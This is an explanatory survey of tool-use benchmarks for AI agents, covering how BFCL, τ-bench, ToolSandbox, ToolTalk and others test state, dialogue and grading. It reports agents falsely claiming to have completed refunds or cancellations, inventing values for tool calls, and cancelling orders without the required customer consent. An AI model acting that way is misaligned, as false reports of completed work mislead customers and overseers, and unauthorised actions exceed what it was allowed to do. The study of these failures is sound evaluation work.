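# Tool-use benchmarks for AI agents: how they test state, dialogue and interaction

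## How models call tools and how benchmarks test them

A language model takes in text and produces text. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, a program carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as text. Tools let a model search a database, send an email or issue a refund. A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that test this ability. Each task gives a model some tools and something to do with them, and a grader, usually a program, scores the attempt. Researchers use the scores to compare models, and companies use them to help decide whether a model is ready to deal with customers.

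### Tools, calls and the agent loop

A model's only information about a tool comes from a *tool schema*, a description of the function and its arguments that a developer supplies along with the conversation. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists the main fields as the function's name, a description of when and how to use it, and its arguments. Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service model two tools. `find_orders` takes an email address and returns that customer's orders, and `cancel_order` takes an order number and cancels the order. The schemas contain nothing about the code or the database behind the tools.

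A customer named Dana, signed in under her email address, asks the shop to cancel the desk lamp she ordered yesterday. Her message has no order number, so the model cannot cancel anything yet. It first outputs a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments: `find_orders(email="dana@example.com")`. The shop's program runs the search and returns two orders that have not shipped, number 1042 for a desk lamp and number 1037 for a kettle. The model then outputs `cancel_order(order_id="1042")`. The program changes the order's status to "cancelled", starts a refund of 38 dollars and returns a confirmation. The model tells Dana that the lamp order is cancelled and her refund is on its way to her card.

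The model ran none of this code. It only "emits a structured request", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models. The surrounding program sends the model the conversation and the schemas, runs any calls that come back, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole thing again, until the model replies without a call. This cycle is the *agent loop*, and an *agent* is a language model that calls tools repeatedly in this loop, reading each result before it acts again. The program affects the score because a test of an agent tests the model and the software around it together, as Anthropic's engineering guide to such tests, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, explains.

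A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. A *user turn* is one message from the user. The agent may make several tool calls before the user writes again. Dana's case has one user turn and two tool calls, and a harder case might have a dozen of each.

The two calls in the example differ in a way that matters for testing. Behind the tools lies a *world state*, here the shop's database, and only the second call alters it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write the running of a tool as

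Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

where d is the tool, u the arguments, s the world state before the call, f the feedback that goes to the model and s′ the state afterwards. For `find_orders`, s′ is the same as s. For `cancel_order`, s′ has a cancelled order and a new refund in it. The model receives f and never sees s′ directly, so an agent's account of what it has done can come apart from what the database holds.

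### The parts of a benchmark task

To make a test out of Dana's request, a benchmark's authors have to fix several things in advance. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an audit of four families of tool-use tests, define a task by the user's query, the starting state, the available tools and the expected outcome. Conversations need one more part, a source for whatever the user says after the first message. In the order example the parts look like this:

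- The request is to cancel the desk lamp.
- The starting world state is a database with two open orders under Dana's email address.
- The available tools are `find_orders` and `cancel_order`, perhaps among others that the task does not need.
- The user's messages come from a single fixed text, from a script, or from a program that plays Dana and answers the agent.
- The success rule might be that order 1042 ends up cancelled and order 1037 does not.

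Changing any one of these makes a different test. If the starting state lists the lamp as already shipped, the right response may be to explain that it is too late to cancel. Without `cancel_order`, the agent should tell Dana that it cannot help, but it may make something up instead. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, includes tasks that lack a needed tool. In one, the agent had no way to find the current time. OpenAI's GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to a tool that computes time differences, and the run scored zero.

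Ambiguous wording in a request can also make a task a poor test. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They found shop tasks in which the customer wanted to pay "with the credit card" but had several cards on file, so an agent could choose a reasonable card and still fail. Anthropic recommends checking that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether a run passed.

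The success rule is the hardest part to get right. In an audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts reread 496 runs and disagreed with the benchmark's official verdict on 92 of them.

### Four design questions

Lu and colleagues argued that a realistic test of tool use has to be stateful, conversational and interactive. Benchmarks differ in whether tool calls make lasting changes, whether a user replies, and whether the agent follows its own path. They also differ in what the grader inspects. These differences can determine whether the same model passes or fails Dana's task.

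In the simplest kind of test, tool calls make no lasting change, so `cancel_order` doesn't cancel anything. The grader compares the text of the call with a recorded one, or a stand-in program returns the same confirmation whatever the order number. If the grader only looks for the right call somewhere in the run, an agent can pass even if it cancels the kettle, sees its mistake and then cancels the lamp. With a database behind the tool, Dana's kettle order would stay cancelled after the agent cancelled the lamp.

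Cuadron and colleagues compared runs of three models on τ-bench with successful reference runs, counting separately the calls that change data and the calls that only read it. Each extra or missing data-changing call cut the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and the domain. The 96% figure was for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, where each extra or missing read-only call cut the odds by 19%. In the other cases, a read-only mismatch reduced them by 11% or less. Part of this gap arises because τ-bench scores a run largely by the final contents of its database, which read-only calls cannot alter. But customers also care mostly about what the agent changes, and Dana would not mind if it looked up her orders twice.

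Whether an agent passes can depend on whether a user replies. Suppose the agent finds order 1042 and asks Dana whether it is the right one before cancelling it, as many shops would want. In a test with one fixed message, nobody answers, so the run ends with the order still open and the agent fails. The same agent passes if a simulated user plays Dana and says yes.

Conversation also makes tasks harder, because people seldom give all the details at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split instructions from single-message benchmarks into pieces, which a simulated user handed over one at a time. The models averaged 90% when they had the whole instruction at the start and 65% when it came in pieces. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap may well be out of date, but the result shows that single-message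 scores need not carry over to conversation.

Some benchmarks place a model in the middle of a conversation that somebody else produced and score only its next step, which is called off-policy evaluation. In an on-policy run, the agent continues from the results of its own earlier actions. Suppose an agent tends to skip the lookup and invent an order number. If the recorded conversation already contains the lookup and its result, the agent only has to copy 1042 into the next call to pass, even though it would have failed in an on-policy run. Off-policy evaluation can also penalize an agent that would complete the task. If an agent tries `cancel_order` too early, gets an error message, runs the lookup and then cancels the lamp, it has done what Dana needed, but its first step does not match the record.

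The last part to explain is the grader. The table below uses a version of the task in which Dana can reply and the shop's rules require her consent before any cancellation. The recorded solution is one lookup followed by one cancellation.

| What the agent does | Calls match the recorded ones | Database ends as expected | No cancellation without consent | Last message reports the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
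| Looks up the orders twice, gets Dana's consent, cancels the lamp | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the orders, cancels the lamp without asking | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up the orders, gets Dana's consent, says the lamp is cancelled but never calls `cancel_order` | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A grader that reads only the last message would pass all three runs, including the one in which nothing happened. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

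Checking only the database has limits, and cases like the second run in the table are common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reexamined runs that τ-bench had counted as successes and judged that between 27% and 78% of them concealed breaches of procedure. Some breaches are worse than others, and the percentages are less certain than the results of a database check because the framework relies partly on language models to spot breaches. A fixed expected outcome can also be too narrow. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had planned for, and the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

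### From single calls to conversations

Research systems such as Toolformer and ReAct taught language models to call outside software before commercial products did. The feature became widely available to developers on June 13, 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained to recognise when a function was needed and to write its arguments in the right format. That year's benchmarks, including API-Bank and ToolBench, mostly tested whether a model could choose the right function, fill in its arguments and produce a valid call.

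Measuring this made sense at the time, but ordinary software now does part of the job. OpenAI's models have a strict mode, which OpenAI says makes calls reliably follow the schema. A schema can guarantee that an order number has the right type, but not that the model has picked the lamp rather than the kettle.

From 2024 onward, new benchmarks such as τ-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld put databases behind the tools, and τ-bench and ToolSandbox also added simulated users. Xu and colleagues describe the change as a move from testing whether single calls are correct to testing whether long chains of calls work from end to end. The dates are rough, since API-Bank and ToolTalk, both from 2023, already had tools that changed data, though they tested models inside recorded conversations.

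Building a small artificial world for each test takes a lot of work, but using the real world has worse drawbacks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such artificial worlds, lists the problems with letting agents practise in the real one: cost, safety, privacy, and the impossibility of running the same situation twice. No shop would let an untested model handle live orders. With an artificial database, testers can restore Dana's two orders after every run and give each model the same start.

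The move also followed what companies wanted agents to do. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that acts for someone leaves changes behind. In 2023, OpenAI was already advising developers to have users confirm before a model sent an email, posted online or made a purchase.

An agent can also do harm by failing to act, for example by telling a customer that a refund has been processed when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench by models from eight families and looked for failed runs in which the agent claimed to have completed an action. These made up 45% of the failures on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks, or roughly one run in ten in each domain. Advani found them by searching closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed", and human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5%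 of a sample of 200. Any errors in τ²-bench's verdicts would affect the count, since a successful run wrongly marked as failed would look like a false claim.

On the telecom tasks in the same benchmark, the share was only 3%. In those tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works. Advani suspects that this checking keeps false claims low, but the data include only one domain of this kind, which is not enough to confirm it.

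## Which benchmarks test state, dialogue and interaction

Six of the benchmarks in the table below test state, dialogue and interaction: ToolSandbox, τ-bench, τ²-bench, VitaBench, AppWorld-UL and CRM-Agent-Bench. Their tools change lasting data, a simulated user answers the agent, and each run follows from the agent's own actions. The benchmarks in the other seven rows each lack at least one of these properties.

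BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, has two rows because it began with single requests and later added conversations. The second row is based on *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), which examined the source code of BFCL's multi-turn grader. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds some AppWorld tasks so that the agent needs information from a user. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store purchases and travel. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from Salesforce, has agents work on customer records in nine business domains.

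*TOOLTURNS* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) combines ToolBench's large catalogue of web services with a simulated user who leaves out details and asks follow-up questions. The rows for ToolBench, API-Bank, τ²-bench and VitaBench draw on the paper's survey of earlier benchmarks.

The third column covers state dependency, where one tool works only if another has already put the world in the right state. A dash means that none of the comparisons discussed below classifies the benchmark on this point.

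| Benchmark | Calls change state | State dependency | User | Run | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | No | No | One fixed message | One step | Calls |
| BFCL, multi-turn | Yes | In places | Scripted | Agent's own | State and call results after each user turn |
| ToolBench | No | No | One fixed message | Agent's own | LLM judge |
| API-Bank | Yes | Not tested | Recorded | Recorded | Calls |
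| ToolTalk | Yes | In places | Recorded | Recorded, but the agent's own within a user turn | Calls, including wrong actions |
| ToolSandbox | Yes | Yes, by design | Simulated | Agent's own | Milestones and minefields |
| τ-bench | Yes | Not tested | Simulated | Agent's own | Final state, facts told to the user |
| τ²-bench | Yes | — | Simulated, with its own tools in telecom | Agent's own | Task outcomes |
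| VitaBench | Yes | — | Simulated | Agent's own | Outcomes, against a rubric |
| AppWorld | Yes | — | One fixed message | Agent's own | Final state, including unwanted changes |
| AppWorld-UL | Yes | — | Simulated | Agent's own | Final state, questions the agent had to ask |
| ToolTurns | No | No | Simulated | Agent's own | LLM judge |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Yes | — | Simulated | Agent's own | Calls, their order and final state; LLM judge for replies |

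An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another model succeeded. Milestones are events that must happen during a run, and minefields are events that must not.

ToolSandbox is the only benchmark in the table that reports state dependency as a separate test category. In one of its tasks, the agent must turn on the phone's cellular service before it can send a text message, but the user never mentions the service. Other benchmarks include similar dependencies without reporting them separately. In BFCL's travel service, booking a flight uses up a price quote that an earlier call stored. ToolTalk's account-deletion tool works only if the user is logged in, and logging in requires a separate tool.

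ToolTalk is also hard to place in the column for runs. In *TOOLTALK*, Farn and Shin (2023) let the model call simulated tools and read the results until it answers the user. Their program then discards what the model did and puts the recorded calls and reply into the conversation before the next user message. An agent can correct a mistake within one user turn, but it never has to continue a conversation affected by its mistakes in earlier turns.

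In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the effects of the agent's earlier calls persist, but its questions get no answer, so it fails a turn if it stops to ask permission before deleting a file. Kovalenko and Redchych define a destructive call as one that deletes data, contacts other people, spends money or acts in the physical world. They found that the recorded solution makes such a call without asking first in 322 of the 734 user turns in the basic set of conversations. Two other sets add a turn in which a needed function or argument is missing. The agent should hold off in that turn, so asking for information doesn't count against it.

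Comparing AppWorld with AppWorld-UL gives some idea of how much a user adds to the difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which wrote code to call the apps. It succeeded on 85.3% of the original AppWorld tasks and 41.8% of the rebuilt ones, though the second figure uses a stricter measure that also requires the agent to ask every necessary question. When the prompt included the user's answers from the start, the agent completed 78.1% of the rebuilt tasks. Most of the added difficulty therefore lay in getting the information, although the rebuilt tasks are also somewhat harder in themselves.

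### How large the benchmarks are

The first six rows of the next table show counts that Lu and colleagues made in 2024. The other figures come from the newer papers, which did not count messages in the same way.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | Messages per run | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,000 | 1,193 | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| ToolBench | 1,625 | 3,917 | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| API-Bank | 261 | 73 | 3.9 | 2.04 |
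| ToolTalk | 78 | 28 | 7.4 | 3.68 |
| ToolSandbox | 1,032 | 34 | 13.9 | 3.80 |
| τ-bench | 165 | 24 | 29.3 | 4.48 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 800 | 128 | — | 5.7 in the basic set's recorded solutions |
| τ²-bench | 279 | 38 for the agent, 30 for the telecom user | — | — |
| VitaBench | 400 | 66 | — | — |
| AppWorld-UL | 516 | About 475 | — | — |
| ToolTurns | 2,620 | 11,004 | — | 3.6 or more, depending on the model |
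| CRM-Agent-Bench | 555 | — | — | 2.1 to 7.7, depending on the model |

The "turns" in the fourth column are Lu and colleagues' counts of all messages between the user, the agent and the tools. Farn and Shin counted only user turns in ToolTalk and found 178 in 78 conversations, an average of 2.3 per conversation, compared with Lu and colleagues' 7.4. Lu and colleagues set the number at two for BFCL's single requests. BFCL's average of 0.78 calls is below one probably because some cases test whether a model avoids calling irrelevant tools.

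In Lu and colleagues' figures, τ-bench has twice as many messages per dialogue as ToolSandbox and more calls, while ToolTalk has nearly as many calls as ToolSandbox. These figures don't support their claim that ToolSandbox has far more calls and turns per dialogue than other benchmarks.

These averages also depend on the agent that produced the runs. On CRM-Agent-Bench's 555 tasks, Banerjee and colleagues recorded an average of 2.09 calls per task for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 and 7.68 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Both were among the three weakest of the sixteen systems, so neither a low call count nor a high one is evidence of good performance. Lu and colleagues took ToolSandbox's averages from runs by GPT-4o and ToolBench's from runs by ToolLlama, so part of the gap between those two rows may come from the models rather than the tasks.

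Task counts can be misleading because many tasks are variants of one another. BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks are 200 conversations in four versions. Chen and colleagues built AppWorld-UL's 516 tasks from 34 AppWorld scenarios. In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues altered the tools in eight ways, for example by adding irrelevant ones or removing descriptions, and every category count is a multiple of eight. The 1,032 tasks are therefore probably 129 situations in eight versions each, and some of those situations are rewordings of others. An agent that misunderstands one situation may fail all eight versions, so a thousand such tasks provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) deliberately used a small set of carefully checked tasks and ran each one several times.

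Counts of tools vary even more, partly because "tool" can mean either a single function or, as in ToolBench, a web service that may offer several. Gholami and colleagues give ToolBench's catalogue as 3,451 tools with 16,464 functions, while Lu and colleagues give 3,917, which matches neither number. ToolTurns draws on 11,004 of those functions, but each task gives the agent only 26.5 of them on average, with a median of 15. ToolTalk gives the model all 28 of its tools every time. If the difficulty lies in choosing from the list provided, ToolTurns is no harder in this respect than ToolTalk, although its catalogue is about four hundred times larger. Its wider range tests whether a model can use services it has rarely or never encountered.

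Smaller differences come from counting different parts of a benchmark. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues list 15 shop tools and 13 airline tools, 28 in total, while Lu and colleagues count 24. Counting each tool shared by the two domains once would explain the gap. For API-Bank, Lu and colleagues used only the first two levels of the test and counted 261 cases, while Gholami and colleagues count 314 dialogues.

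Two benchmarks are called ToolBench. Farn and Shin list the one in these tables as ToolLLM and use "ToolBench" for a different benchmark with 232 tools.

### Where the published comparisons disagree

In 2024 Lu and colleagues compared ToolSandbox with five earlier benchmarks under four headings: state dependency, conversational, interactive, and human-authored ground truth (correct answers written by people). In their table, ToolSandbox has a tick under all four, and no other benchmark has more than one. Several of the crosses are out of date or easy to misread, and a few are wrong.

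In their table, Lu and colleagues give API-Bank, ToolTalk and τ-bench a cross for state dependency, although calls change data in all three. They acknowledge this in their text and explain that these benchmarks do not study dependencies between tools. Someone who reads only the table could easily conclude that calls change data only in ToolSandbox. A year earlier, Farn and Shin gave both API-Bank and ToolTalk a tick under "actions", their heading for tools that affect the outside world.

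The cross that τ-bench received for interaction is based on a mistake. Lu and colleagues say an agent must match "a single predetermined sequence" of actions to pass, but Yao and colleagues describe a grader that checks the final database and whether the agent's messages contain certain required facts. An extra lookup like the one in Dana's case therefore does not affect the result.

The criticism still has some force, because Yao and colleagues wrote each τ-bench task so that only one final database counts as correct. An agent can reach that database through many different sequences of actions, but it gets no credit for a different result that would also have satisfied the customer. The shop in τ-bench also lets an agent cancel or modify a pending order only once, so a wrong change is often permanent.

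In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues also compared benchmarks on the order of calls, but they treated checking it as a strength. Businesses often require an agent to validate a transfer before carrying it out, and a grader that examines only the final state cannot detect whether the agent did so. They gave CRM-Agent-Bench and ToolSandbox a tick for enforcing order, but not τ-bench. τ-bench's grader does leave the order free, so the 2024 comparison was wrong to mark it down for fixing the order.

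Lu and colleagues also give ToolTalk and τ-bench too little credit under their last heading, human-authored ground truth, where both get a cross. Farn and Shin wrote ToolTalk's conversations and correct tool calls by hand. They used GPT-4 only to suggest scenarios for the 50 harder conversations, and wrote the 28 easy ones without that help. The cross is easier to justify for τ-bench. Yao and colleagues wrote and revised the users' instructions themselves, but they could make the correct answer by copying calls from an agent's run and editing them. Whether that counts as human authorship depends on how much they edited, which a tick or a cross cannot show.

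Lu and colleagues described BFCL as a test of single, self-contained requests with tools that kept no state. Its third version, released later in 2024, added multi-turn tasks with eight simulated services, whose state is checked after every user turn. An updated comparison table would need at least a partial tick for state dependency. The cross for conversation could stay, since Lu and colleagues wanted a user who responds to the agent.

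The disagreement over BFCL has continued into 2026. Banerjee and colleagues rate its coverage of state that an agent changes as only "limited or indirect", while Kovalenko and Redchych say its multi-turn grader checks the final state. Banerjee and colleagues are probably rating the whole leaderboard, including its single calls, and Kovalenko and Redchych only the multi-turn part. Listing single calls and multi-turn tasks in separate rows removes the conflict.

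The "judge-free" heading in Kovalenko and Redchych's table mixes repeatable scoring with repeatable conversations. They define the term as deterministic scoring but withhold the tick from τ-bench because a language model plays its user. The simulated user makes τ-bench's conversations vary from run to run, but a program grades each finished run and always returns the same verdict on it. People who want to avoid errors by LLM judges therefore have no reason to rule out τ-bench on this ground, though people who need exactly repeatable conversations do.

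### How the choice of headings favours each benchmark

Researchers usually build a benchmark because the existing ones lack something, so they naturally compare benchmarks on that property, and the new one tends to compare well. For each of five comparisons, the table below lists the headings used and one that would have been less favorable to the new benchmark.

| Comparison | Main headings | A heading that would count against the new benchmark |
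|---|---|---|
| Farn and Shin, ToolTalk | Dialogue, complex tasks, actions, automated grading | A user who reacts to the agent |
| Lu and colleagues, ToolSandbox | State dependency, conversation, interaction, human-authored answers | Written company rules that the agent must follow |
| Gholami and colleagues, ToolTurns | Size, range of tools, user interaction, what the grader measures | Tools that change state |
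| Banerjee and colleagues, CRM-Agent-Bench | Reactive user, changing state, order of calls, correct process and outcome together, no outside services | Protection for every record that the task does not mention |
| Kovalenko and Redchych, CAREFUL-Bench | Declared effects, no judge, answers to proposals, extra calls, widely used tools | A user who can converse freely |

Company rules are central to τ-bench, where agents have to apply a shop's or an airline's written policy. ToolSandbox has no comparable rules, and Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the problems it leaves out. CAREFUL-Bench adds new scoring and a user who answers the agent to BFCL's multi-turn tasks. This user is a program that approves or refuses proposed actions with set replies, which makes the conversations repeatable but less realistic.

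Gholami and colleagues describe each benchmark in words rather than with ticks, which leaves less room for misreading. They also warn that a large catalogue is not a measure of difficulty and that their wide coverage does not mean better modelling of state. Even so, ToolTurns stands out in their table for its range of tools, but none of the table's headings shows that these tools return stored answers or, where none exists, answers made up by a language model. A call to one of these tools cannot change a database that the next call reads.

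Banerjee and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark, CRM-Agent-Bench, protects only the records that a task's authors have listed. AppWorld and STATE-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark for business workflows, protect unrelated records more broadly. To test the narrower check, Banerjee and colleagues added a stray one-dollar transfer between two accounts after a valid purchase. The run still passed because the task didn't mention those balances. They constructed this case themselves and did not observe an agent doing it, so it shows that the check can miss unwanted changes but not how often agents make them.

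A comparison can also make a new benchmark look better by leaving out an older one. Kovalenko and Redchych's table has headings for declared effects and extra calls, and only CAREFUL-Bench has a full tick under either. The table omits ToolTalk, which would have earned at least partial credit for both in 2023. Farn and Shin labelled each ToolTalk tool by whether it could affect the outside world, failed any conversation in which the assistant took a wrong action, and reported the share of the assistant's calls that matched the recorded solution. CAREFUL-Bench goes further because it determines effects by running each function and comparing the state before and after, and it separates repeated writes from needless reads.

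Chen and colleagues make their comparison in prose, arguing that earlier benchmarks with users have small environments with few tools, many of which change nothing. The point about size is fair, since AppWorld-UL has about 475 functions and ToolSandbox has 34. The point about tools that change nothing is weaker, because 13 of the 28 tools in τ-bench write to the database, and an agent needs read-only tools to find the right record to change.

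## Matching calls against recorded answers

The easiest way to score a tool call is to compare it with a recorded answer. BFCL does this for single requests. API-Bank, ToolTalk, ToolDial and DialogTool do it within conversations whose earlier turns are fixed. The method works well when a step has one right answer, but badly when it has several and the benchmark includes only some of them.

### How BFCL checks one call

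A syntax tree breaks a line of code into its parts. For a tool call, these are the function's name and each argument with its value. Because BFCL compares trees rather than text, spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference.

Suppose a customer asks the shop for "desk lamps under 40 dollars". The model's `search_products` tool requires a category (text) and a maximum price (a decimal number). The recorded answer accepts "desk lamp" or "desk lamps" as the category and 40 as the price. The table applies the steps that *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated guide for developers, lists for BFCL to two calls.

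| Step | Rule | `search_products(category="desk lamps", max_price=40)` | `search_products(category="desk lighting", max_price=40)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the call | The text must break down into a function name and named arguments | Pass | Pass |
| Function name | It must match the recorded name | Pass | Pass |
| Arguments | All required ones must be there, and none from outside the schema | Pass | Pass |
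| Types | Each value must have the right type, though a whole number may stand in for a decimal | Pass | Pass |
| Values | Each value must be on the list of accepted ones | Pass | Fail |

The second call fails even though the shop's search might well return the same lamps. BFCL keeps its accepted answers in a separate folder named "possible_answer", as NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* shows, and counts a correct value as an error if it isn't listed there. The comparison ignores small differences in spacing and punctuation. There is little risk of a wrong verdict on an order number, which has only one correct form, but the risk is higher for a search phrase, which may have dozens of correct forms.

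Matching calls against recorded answers is fast and easy to extend. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the method can cover thousands of functions because the functions never have to run. It also gives the same result every time, which is why *Notation Matters* (2026), which tested different ways of writing schemas and calls, rated BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks.

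A call can match the recorded answer and still crash when it runs. The first version of BFCL therefore also executed some calls, as *APIGen* (2024) describes, but the current version has no category for executed calls.

BFCL also has questions in Java and JavaScript. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), from IBM, argues that these partly test a model's knowledge of each language's syntax, such as how to create an object. A model could choose the right function and values and still be marked wrong. The current version of BFCL still has 150 of these questions.

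### Parallel calls and requests that need no call

In BFCL's "multiple" category, the model sees several functions but has to make only one call. In the "parallel" category, each request needs several calls. For example, if a customer asks where orders 1042 and 1037 are, the model must call a tracking tool exactly twice, once for each order number, but either call can come first. Another category combines both difficulties.

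*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) notes that no call in these single-turn categories uses the output of another. They could not include Dana's request to cancel her lamp order, because the agent has to look up the order number before it can cancel. A high score on parallel calls is therefore not evidence that a model can carry out a chain of calls.

BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from making a call when no function fits. One question asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only function on offer computes body mass index, so the recorded answer is empty. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, says a model may explain that no function fits or just reply without a call. Since the grader checks only for calls, a model also passes if it gives the wrong area, such as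 50 square metres instead of 25.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that a model that cannot call tools at all also passes the no-call tests. In the *ToLeaP* (2025) results, Llama-3.2-1B, gemma-2-2b-it and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 100% on the no-call tests and zero in every other category. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model of similar size that did make calls, got 53% of the simple calls right but only 8% of the basic no-call tests. The no-call score is therefore useful only alongside a score for requests that need a call.

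### From the first version to V4

BFCL comes from Gorilla, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that also trains models to call functions. The first version contained only single requests. When Willison (2024) linked to it in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* on March 13, 2024, Gorilla's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten.

The second version, "Live", followed on August 20, 2024, and added what Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes as data from companies and open-source contributors. The name refers to where the questions came from, but it has caused confusion. *Notation Matters* left out the live questions on the ground that they depend on public services whose responses change. Leaving them out did nothing for reproducibility, because BFCL grades them with the same syntax-tree check as the older questions.

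Gorilla announced the third version, which included conversations with several user turns, on September 21, 2024. The fourth version, from 2025, added web search, tests of memory across conversations, and a measure of how much scores change with the prompt's format. This measure does not count toward the total score. Gorilla's most recent software release is from March 23, 2026.

V4's total gives most weight to the newest parts. The table's weights and question counts come from *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for EvalScope, a software library that runs BFCL. The last column shows results from a sample run of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus in the same documentation, which uses BFCL's release of October 27, 2025.

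| Part of V4 | Added in | Questions | Weight | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests written by experts | V1 | 1,150 | 10% | 85% |
| Single requests from users | V2 | 1,351 | 10% | 85% |
| Requests that need no call | V1 and V2 | 1,124 | 10% | 95% |
| Conversations of several user turns | V3 | 800 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Web search and memory | V4 | 665 | 40% | 35.8% |

Qwen-Plus's total was 52.1%, but it would have been 67.7% if all five parts had counted equally. The run used only ten questions per category, too few to rank the model against others, but the difference shows how much the weights matter. Single requests make up 71% of the questions but only 30% of the total score. The web search and memory part has the largest weight, but its 665 questions come from only 100 searches, each in two versions, and 155 memory questions, each asked with three kinds of storage.

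Total scores from different versions of BFCL are not comparable. IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling scored 84.71% overall on June 25, 2024, when BFCL contained only single requests, so that score does not show that it was a better agent than Qwen-Plus. An incomplete run can also lower the total, because Gorilla's software counts skipped categories as zero.

BFCL's web search questions make the benchmark less reproducible because they send queries to a commercial search service, so two models tested months apart may see different results. According to EvalScope, a tester without a key for the service may also get a score of zero, the same score as a model that cannot search.

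Patil and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. Stanford AIMS's *BFCL*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that it can still distinguish between strong models. Both statements concern the benchmark as a whole, and the newer parts probably account for most of the remaining room for improvement.

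### Scoring the next step of a recorded conversation

Off-policy evaluation extends the same idea to dialogue by comparing the model's next step with the one in a recorded conversation. The four main benchmarks of this kind differ in how strictly they compare the steps and in whether the model receives the results of its own calls.

For *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), computer science students wrote 400 conversations at an average cost of eight dollars each, and the researchers kept 314, which contain 753 calls. The program resets the databases before each evaluation. A predicted call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the recorded call and returns the same result. Two calls with different text can therefore both be correct, which the syntax-tree check allows only if somebody listed both as answers.

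API-Bank also scores the model's reply by how much of its wording overlaps with the recorded reply. This works poorly because a correct reply in different words gets little credit. GPT-4 got 60% of the calls right and GPT-3.5 got 47%, but GPT-3.5 scored higher on replies. About 18% of GPT-4's mistakes were calls that the program couldn't parse, because GPT-4 sometimes made several at once when the instructions allowed only one.

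ToolTalk, from Farn and Shin, runs the model's calls within each user turn and has more detailed matching rules. The grader compares the calls with the recorded ones as follows:

- For an action tool, one that can affect the outside world, the grader compares arguments. Lists of email recipients may be in any order. Free text, such as the body of a message, matches if a language model's numerical representations of the two texts have a cosine similarity above 0.9.
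- An optional argument counts only if the recorded call has a value for it. Otherwise the model may fill it in or leave it out.
- For any other tool, such as a search, the grader ignores the arguments and requires identical results.
- An action is incorrect if it matches no recorded call and ran without an error. An email or message to an invalid recipient also counts, despite the error.

Let G be the set of recorded calls, P the model's calls, M the matches between them, A the model's actions and I its incorrect actions. Then

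recall = |M| / |G|, precision = |M| / |P|, incorrect action rate = |I| / |A|

and a conversation succeeds only if recall is 1 and I is empty. An assistant that searches the inbox three times instead of once loses precision but still succeeds. If it sends a message to the wrong person and then to the right one, it fails, which seems right, since nobody can unsend the first message. The similarity threshold is a weaker point, because two messages that differ only in the hour of a meeting may well score above 0.9.

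The June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded in 50% of the harder conversations, and about a quarter of its actions in them were incorrect. These results are far too old to show what models can do now. Farn and Shin could also sort the failures by turn, which is more useful today. In 32% of its failed turns, GPT-4 called a tool before the user had given the necessary details, usually with made-up values.

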